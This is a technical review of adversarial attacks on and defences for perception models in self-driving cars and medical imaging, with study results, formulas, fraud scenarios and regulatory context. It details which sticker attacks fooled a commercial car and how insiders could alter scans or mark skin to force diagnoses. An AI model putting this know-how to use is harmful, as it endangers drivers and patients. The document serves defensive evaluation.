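The later parts of a driving system can absorb an error or make it worse. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace each attack through the software as a chain of errors. They ask how precisely the attacker controls each error, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears. Each error leads to the next only under certain conditions. For example, the planner brakes hard only for something nearby.

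Simplified test systems can leave out the parts that reduce the effect of errors. Some researchers have made a parked car's position appear to shift slightly to attack the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. Baidu Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving, so this attack could fail there. Apollo also runs the attacked neural network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that works on three connected research models may therefore have no effect on a complete system.

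Other errors grow. Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced three faults into recordings of real drives and observed the effects:

- They switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and opened a new track, which was too short for the system to predict where the car would go.
- They delayed the LiDAR data by one second. A detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
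- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The system wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

In each case the researchers inserted the fault in software, so the results show how sensitive the system is but not whether an attacker could cause the same fault on a road. The results are also single demonstrations. They are mainly useful for choosing scenarios for a driving test, which should include brief label changes and delays as well as missing objects.

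The stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues show that an average over frames poorly predicts what the car does. The original stickers hid the sign from YOLO v5 in an average of 41.0% of frames and never made the car run it. Stickers redesigned to attack the whole driving system raised that average to 62.3%, and at 35 mph the car went from always stopping to never stopping. Within the range of distances that decides whether the car stops, the stickers' success rate rose more, from 26.6% to 57.4%.

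The reassuring result for the original stickers also depended on hard braking. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 35 mph, that is about 20 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared and 36 metres at a gentler, more comfortable 3.4. With the gentler braking, the original stickers caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. YOLO v5 also missed clean signs in about half of frames or more beyond 30 metres, so the detector's short range probably contributed to these violations.

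Results for signs may not carry over to people. In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested an older adversarial T-shirt pattern, designed without considering trackers or planners. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds. Redesigning the pattern for the whole system raised this to 82%. The exact figures are uncertain because the team added the patterns to video digitally and the comparison lacks a collision rate for an ordinary shirt. They are still evidence that tracking does not make older attacks harmless.

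### Tests on commercial cars

Simulations can only approximate the software in cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car. Wang and colleagues later tested sign recognition in four commercial cars. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four, but published a list of five models that includes them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024.

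Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both, so there were five functions to test. The team used three published hiding attacks and designed a version of each against each of two public detectors, which gave six designs per function and 30 combinations in all. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign by the time a driver would need it.

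All the cars displayed every clean sign. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average was 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks and tested them on other research models. Both successes were against one car's stop-sign function, and that car's speed-limit function resisted every attack.

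Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

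This memory changes the odds. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's chance of success in stretch $j$. Then

$$P_{hide}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{create}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\,(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while a false sign, which needs to work in only one, succeeds 97% of the time. For white-box attacks on research detectors, the formula lowers the calculated success rates of two hiding attacks from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The rate for a third attack falls only from 87.1% to 45.1%, so memory doesn't stop an attack that works at nearly every distance.

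The formula treats the stretches as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. A sticker that works at 30 metres in a certain light is more likely than average to work at 25 metres. If the outcome were the same in every stretch, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 50% of the time, not 3%.

Memory also does not explain which car was vulnerable. Two attacks worked on a car that remembered stop signs, while all six designs failed on the other car that could read stop signs, even though it did not remember them. The cars' detectors may differ from the research models for which the attacks were designed.

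Under the formula, a filter needs to defeat a hiding attack in only one stretch to protect the car, but it has to block false signs in every stretch. Making the car observe a sign for longer before memorising it would reduce false signs, but would also give the car fewer chances to notice a real sign under attack.

Laboratory studies exaggerated the danger of the attacks in this test. An attacker who copies a published design and sticks it on a stop sign will probably have no effect on most cars. Three failed runs are weak evidence about any one combination, but 84 failed runs across the 28 combinations form a convincing pattern.

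The test conditions also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second and an attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second stretches, the formula gives the attack a 10% chance of success at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The attackers also had no access to the cars' software and didn't adapt their stickers to it.

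An average over 30 combinations is the wrong figure for a manufacturer, because cars of the same model generally run the same software, and a sticker that always fools one car may fool thousands. The results don't justify general alarm about stickers on signs, but no manufacturer can assume from them that its own car is safe. The vulnerable car came from a leading brand, and one of the two attacks that fooled the car had succeeded less than 20% of the time when the attack's designers tested it on research models it wasn't made for.

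### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum score and prescribes no particular test.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most AI in cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval rules, under which authorities approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when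 adding to those rules. Medical devices follow a different route, which the next section covers.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, applies to all new cars in the EU. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks. Before each type of vehicle is approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks, reduce them and test its security measures. The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention adversarial examples. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Whether a sticker on a stop sign counts is open to interpretation, since the attacker never touches the car. A cautious manufacturer would include it in the risk assessment anyway.

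ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, system design, testing and the evidence behind a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. It is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it. It is a good framework for organising test results, but a developer still has to decide which attacks to test and what failure rate to accept.

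### What a credible report of a defence must state

Since none of these texts prescribes a test, a buyer or regulator has to judge the developer's own report. It should contain the following:

- The threat model, with numbers: the area and number of patches, where they may be, which sensors the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows. "Robust to patches" is not a testable claim.
- The exact version of the system, including thresholds, tracker settings and hardware. If the developer changes the defence after the test, someone has to design a new adaptive attack.
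- Performance on clean inputs for each important class and range of distances, with false alarms per hour and the delay per frame.
- The same tests on the undefended system and, where relevant, on adversarial training alone.
- How the adaptive attack worked, who designed it, which attempts failed and how success changed as the search ran longer. If success was still rising at the end, the search was too short.
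- The checks for gradient masking, including attacks that need no gradient and, for a random defence, attacks that average over many runs.
- Accuracy against the best attack for each image or scene, as well as against each attack separately.
- For a certified defence, the limits of the proof and the certified accuracy within them.
- For physical tests, the number of objects and independent trials, the distances, angles, light and speeds, and whether the testers designed the objects against the defended system.
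- For driving tests, how often the vehicle ran a sign, hit something or braked needlessly, with and without the attack, and how hard it could brake.
- The attacks that succeeded and the kinds of attack that nobody tried.
- How an outside team can repeat the tests, preferably with the code and the trained model.

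## Applying the defences to medical imaging

An attacker can change a medical image by altering the scene (with a mark on the skin or an object in the X-ray field), the camera (with a film on the lens, for example) or the stored file. Most medical research has studied edited files, so its results may not apply to physical attacks on the scene or the camera.

| Where the change happens | What researchers have tested | Can a digital signature reveal it? |
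|---|---|---|
| On or beside the patient | Surgical ink next to moles, which was accidental | No |
| On the camera | A printed film on the lens, with three skin-cancer apps | No |
| In the stored file | Patches, faint noise and altered tissue in several kinds of scan | Yes, if the scanner signs the image first |

Researchers have also tested physical attacks outside skin imaging. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists a 2022 study of physical attacks on models that classify COVID cases.

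### Who would have a motive

The most likely attacker may be someone who takes or pays for the image. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) describe several scenarios in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. US dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model to confirm that surgery was needed, a dishonest doctor could alter the images to get that result. A company testing a cancer drug could make tumours appear to shrink. An insurer could alter mildly positive eye scans to avoid paying for surgery.

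These scenarios are hypothetical, but people do have incentives to carry them out. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) give further examples in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, such as a patient who exaggerates an injury to get treatment sooner.

An insider has advantages that someone putting stickers on road signs does not. Medical staff photograph patients from standard positions under controlled lighting, so a pattern doesn't have to work across many distances and angles. The insider can also choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway. If the attacker is the treating doctor, that doctor's reading can't serve as a check on the model.

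### Patches on eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers based on ResNet-50: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They then added patches to the test images digitally. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
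|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Patch made from a real image of the wrong class | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has the model | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The patches made from real images show how much damage comes from covering part of the picture with misleading content, and the adversarial patterns did far more damage than that. Each task had only two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the patch was steering the model to the wrong one.

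Keeping the model secret offered little protection. The attacker in the last row trained a substitute with the same architecture, which is realistic because many medical models start from the same few public networks. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) also found that attacks without access to a model's internals reliably made skin classifiers less accurate.

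One adversarial patch works on many images, so an attacker could prepare it before taking any pictures. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could attach one to a lens to make every patient test positive. They did not print a patch, and one placed directly on a lens would be out of focus, so their results don't predict how well this would work.

### A film on the lens

In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) tested three apps from public app stores using printed transparent films with faint coloured dots. They designed the films using their own models because they had no access to the apps' internals. They then attached each film to a tablet's camera and photographed skin images on a monitor.

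The next table gives the results for the film designed on ResNet-18. The last column includes only melanomas that the app classified correctly without the film.

| App | Melanomas misclassified, bare lens | Melanomas misclassified, with film | Correct at first, then misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 51 of 67 |
| SkiniveMD | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 8 |
| Blemish Types | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 17 |

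The film did not increase errors on benign moles in any of the apps. It mainly caused the apps to misclassify melanomas, which is the more dangerous kind of error. However, two of the apps recognise several conditions, so they did not necessarily label a misclassified melanoma as harmless.

The exact rates are uncertain. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, Oda and Takemoto took up to three photographs of each image and counted any wrong answer as an error, which raises the error rates. They also compared the film with a bare lens rather than a plain film, so some of the effect could come from placing any film over the lens. That contribution is probably small, since random dots barely affected accuracy in their computer simulations. The apps made errors even without an attack, and SkiniveMD classified only 23 of 40 images correctly.

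A film on the lens is hard for the filters described earlier to handle, because its dots are soft and spread across the picture. Oda and Takemoto suggest comparing photographs from several angles, but they could not test this on the apps. The same phone would take every photograph through the same film, so the comparison needs a second device. Clinic staff can also inspect and clean the lens, which takes less work than any change to the model.

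### Surgical ink as an accidental attack

Surgeons often mark the skin around a mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink.

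| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

Ink marks beside a lesion more than tripled the number of false alarms. The researchers suspect that many melanomas in the training images had ink beside them, so the classifier learned to associate ink with cancer. Nobody designed the marks to fool the classifier, but they made it more likely to report melanoma, a diagnosis that justifies surgery. Someone with a financial motive might therefore be able to produce that diagnosis by drawing on the skin with a pen.

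Cropping acts as a manual input filter. Cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so some of the benefit probably came from removing other background around the mole. Cropping is a good first defence for skin images, but it can't remove a mark on the mole itself or the effect of a film on the lens.

### What training gains and costs

Adversarial training can make a medical model more robust, but the benefit depends heavily on the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* compared networks for close-up skin photographs and found that the more robust designs outperformed mobile-optimised ones by over 25% under attack. ConvNeXt lost little accuracy on unaltered images, while MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 were very hard to defend. This is a problem for phone apps, which often need small networks.

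Making a classifier more robust to artificial image changes may not make it more robust to the variation in real photographs. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested three ways to make skin classifiers less sensitive to minor image changes. All three helped without reducing performance, but the improvement was small on images that varied naturally.

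*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* combines adversarial training with *dual batch normalisation* to try to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images. Networks usually rescale their internal values using averages from the training images. Dual batch normalisation keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images, so that the attacked ones don't distort how the network processes the clean ones.

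Where a loss remains, someone has to decide whether the protection is worth it. If attackers alter a share $a$ of images, and training raises accuracy on those images by $s$ but lowers it on clean ones by $c$, the defence prevents more errors than it causes when

$$a\,s > (1-a)\,c$$

If the defence gains 50 percentage points under attack and loses one point on clean images, it breaks even when about 2% of images are attacked. Few hospitals are likely to face attacks that often, so a hospital could reasonably use the model that is more accurate on clean images. An insurer checking claims could reasonably choose the robust model, because a dishonest clinic might alter most of the images it submits. The formula counts all errors equally, so a developer should repeat the calculation separately for missed diseases and false alarms.

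### Filters and detectors for medical images

*Filtered-ViT* is designed to handle scans corrupted in several places at once. It compares each pixel with its neighbours in windows of three sizes, then replaces the pixel with a weighted median to suppress isolated extreme values. A vision transformer then classifies partial views of the filtered image, as in de-randomised smoothing.

With four patches, each covering 1% of an ImageNet picture, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.8%. An earlier smoothed transformer scored 31.2% and 63.3%. The patches were always in the four corners, and the paper describes no attack designed to get through the filter. The clean accuracy is also puzzling, because it is measured on images without patches but falls from 85.1% in the test with one small patch to 79.8% in the test with four.

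The medical evidence consists of two images with natural artefacts. An ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker in a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. In a brain MRI, the filter reduced false reports of tiny bleeds from 85% to 58%. These results are encouraging for ordinary image faults, but they aren't direct evidence of protection against attacks. A real bleed can also appear as a small dark spot, so a filter that removes such spots might hide disease. The case study doesn't measure how many real bleeds the filtered model misses.

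Yao, He and Zhou (2021) instead designed *Medical Aegis* to raise an alarm when it detects an attack. It compresses the image to remove fine detail, then examines the activity inside the diagnostic network. The attacks they tested could change average values near the end of the network several times over but affected its early layers much less, so Medical Aegis checks both for traces of an attack. They also trained it against attacks on the detector itself.

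Yao and colleagues measured detection with the *AUC*, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Against adaptive attacks, which were designed with full knowledge of Medical Aegis, the AUC was at least 98.7% on eye photographs and chest X-rays. A conventional attack was harder to detect, lowering the AUC to 92.3% on eye photographs. An attacker who knows the defence could also use the conventional attack, so the adaptive attacks were evidently not the strongest possible. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had adapted too closely to the attacks used in training.

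All these attacks made small changes to stored images, so Medical Aegis still needs to be tested against patches, ink and lens films. At one of the alarm thresholds used in the study, it rejects 10% of clean images, so a department that takes 200 scans a day would get 20 false alarms.

### Published defences against informed attackers

Levy and colleagues tested five other medical defences, all from established conferences. They first reproduced each defence's original results, then designed attacks that took the defence into account. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

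| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, detects unusual internal activity | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4.0 |
| GMM, the same with adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retina scan | 99.0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Several networks combined | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3.0 |
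| RBF, added layers that limit responses | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 50.0 | 22.9 |

The combined networks failed completely even though their training included adversarial examples. Levy and colleagues designed a change against each network separately, and the average of those changes fooled all of them. The noise-removal method failed against an attacker who had no access to the protected model. Defences for outlining tumours also performed poorly. When RBF protected a brain MRI model, the model's score for overlap with the true tumour outline fell from 82.9 to 18.5.

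Levy and colleagues used standard networks for two of the defences because the original designs performed poorly on the available data, so those rows may not describe the originals exactly. The results still agree with the broader studies of adaptive attacks.

Some researchers recommend protecting the images instead of relying on a model to recognise tampering. Hospitals can encrypt network traffic, update their image archives and use *digital signatures*. The scanner computes a short code from the image and signs it with a private key. Before analysing the image, the workstation recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a pixel since the scanner signed the image. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field for such signatures, and some scanners can create them.

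This protects stored files much better than any of the five defences, but it can't detect a physical attack. If there is ink on the skin or a film on the lens, the device signs an accurate record of an altered scene.

### What can serve as a second sensor

A hospital can check a model's answer against another image, an earlier examination or a clinician's reading. As with a car's sensors, the check is useful only if the attack doesn't affect both sources in the same way.

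**Another photograph** is the easiest to obtain. Taking it with a second phone avoids any film on the first phone's lens, but the photograph will still show any ink on the skin. False alarms are also a serious problem. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* describes a study in which taking consecutive photographs of the same lesion, or rotating the image, led to wrong diagnoses for up to 22% of skin images. At that rate, raising an alarm for every disagreement could flag about a fifth of patients even when there is no attack, so the clinic would need a more stable classifier before using this check.

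Another view or type of scan can provide more independent information. A pacemaker may overlap the lung in an X-ray from the front, but a side view shows that it lies in the chest wall. Ultrasound doesn't record the colour of ink on skin. But metal can disturb both CT and MRI, so two types of scan don't always fail independently. Reading the scans separately is safer than combining them in one model, because a combined model may share the weakness of fused models in cars.

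Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier one can help detect an attack if the attacker couldn't alter the earlier scan. For example, a large tumour that disappears without treatment is worth checking. However, diseases change between visits, and a new patient may have no earlier scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that comparing images with a patient's older ones can reveal whether someone has substituted another person's scan. That check would miss an adversarial change that left the patient's identifying features intact.

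A clinician's reading is the check that has been tested most directly. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly, including 42 of 44 cancers. Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to pick out the altered mammograms and identified between 29% and 71% of them.

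If a reader's misses were independent of the model's, both would fail on between 20% and 49% of these altered cases. The true figure could be higher, because convincing fakes may fool both. Training the readers with pairs of real and altered images didn't solve the problem, and two of the five became worse at recognising real mammograms.

These attacks on mammograms changed the visible anatomy, so a wrong diagnosis could match what the radiologist saw. A sticker or patch leaves the disease visible, and Zhou and colleagues expect such patches to be easy to spot, so a clinician is probably a better check on physical attacks than the mammogram results suggest. For the check to be independent, the clinician should record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. An insurer worried about fraud needs the scan read by someone who doesn't work for the clinic submitting the claim.

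None of these studies tested a complete system that compares two views, two types of scan or an old and a new examination while someone attacks one of them. The case for those checks rests on how the images are made and on results from vehicles. A hospital that wants to rely on them should first measure how often they flag a mismatch in ordinary patients.

### Testing when the diagnosis is uncertain

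Unlike a stop sign, which has one correct label, a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. If an attack changes a model's answer from pneumonia to fluid around the lungs, the new answer may also be correct. Testers should score each disease separately and check whether the attack hid a finding or only changed which one the model ranked first.

The choice of test images can also make the task too easy. For their chest model, Finlayson and colleagues compared images labelled with a collapsed lung against images labelled "no finding". This excluded patients with other lung diseases, whose images a hospital model would receive every day.

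Disagreement among experts is another source of error, because it can leave test images with wrong labels. In a two-class task, if an attack flips a model's correct answer on a mislabelled image, the new answer matches the label and the score rises. A more reliable test uses images on which several specialists agree and reports uncertain cases separately. Leaving out the uncertain cases would hide the ones that a dishonest clinic is most likely to exploit.

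### Rules for medical devices

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* that regulators should assess a device's resistance to attack before approving it. Since 2023, US law has moved partly in this direction by requiring makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

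The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, includes inputs designed to deceive a model among the threats that makers should consider. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack, so a maker still has to choose a threat model and justify the tests.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. The robustness and cybersecurity requirements described earlier will apply directly to such AI from August 2028.

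Regulatory approval granted on other grounds is weak evidence that a system resists attack. The classifier that surgical ink misled had European approval, and SkiniveMD's developer states that the app complies with European device rules. Dermatology Times reports a review in which only 2% of 420 dermatology apps mentioned CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An updated search in 2026 found 38 AI apps for detecting skin cancer.

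### How hospitals differ from vehicles

Doctors can wait minutes for the results of many scans, so hospitals can use certified defences that are too slow for driving, such as PatchCleanser and MRCert. But a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide a small tumour. The published results for these defences come from everyday photographs and similar tasks, so a developer would have to measure certified accuracy again for each disease.

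A hospital also has staff who can examine the patient, clean the lens, remove an object and repeat the scan. A patient using an app alone at home doesn't have this safeguard. It is weaker when a model makes the diagnosis without a clinician, which the FDA first permitted in 2018 for an eye-disease system.

Hospitals often lack a steady supply of independent measurements. A car collects new data from several sensors many times a second, and from changing positions. A patient may have a single X-ray, and another X-ray or CT scan adds cost and radiation. It makes sense to save extra scans for cases where the model and clinician disagree, or where a wrong answer would lead to surgery or leave a serious disease untreated.

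The most reliable check on a suspected melanoma is a biopsy, but doctors usually take one only when they already suspect cancer. A biopsy can therefore expose an attack that creates a false alarm, though only after the patient has had the procedure. If an attack makes a melanoma look harmless, doctors may not take a biopsy, and the error can remain hidden until the cancer has grown. To find such errors sooner, a clinic could have a specialist re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the model has cleared.
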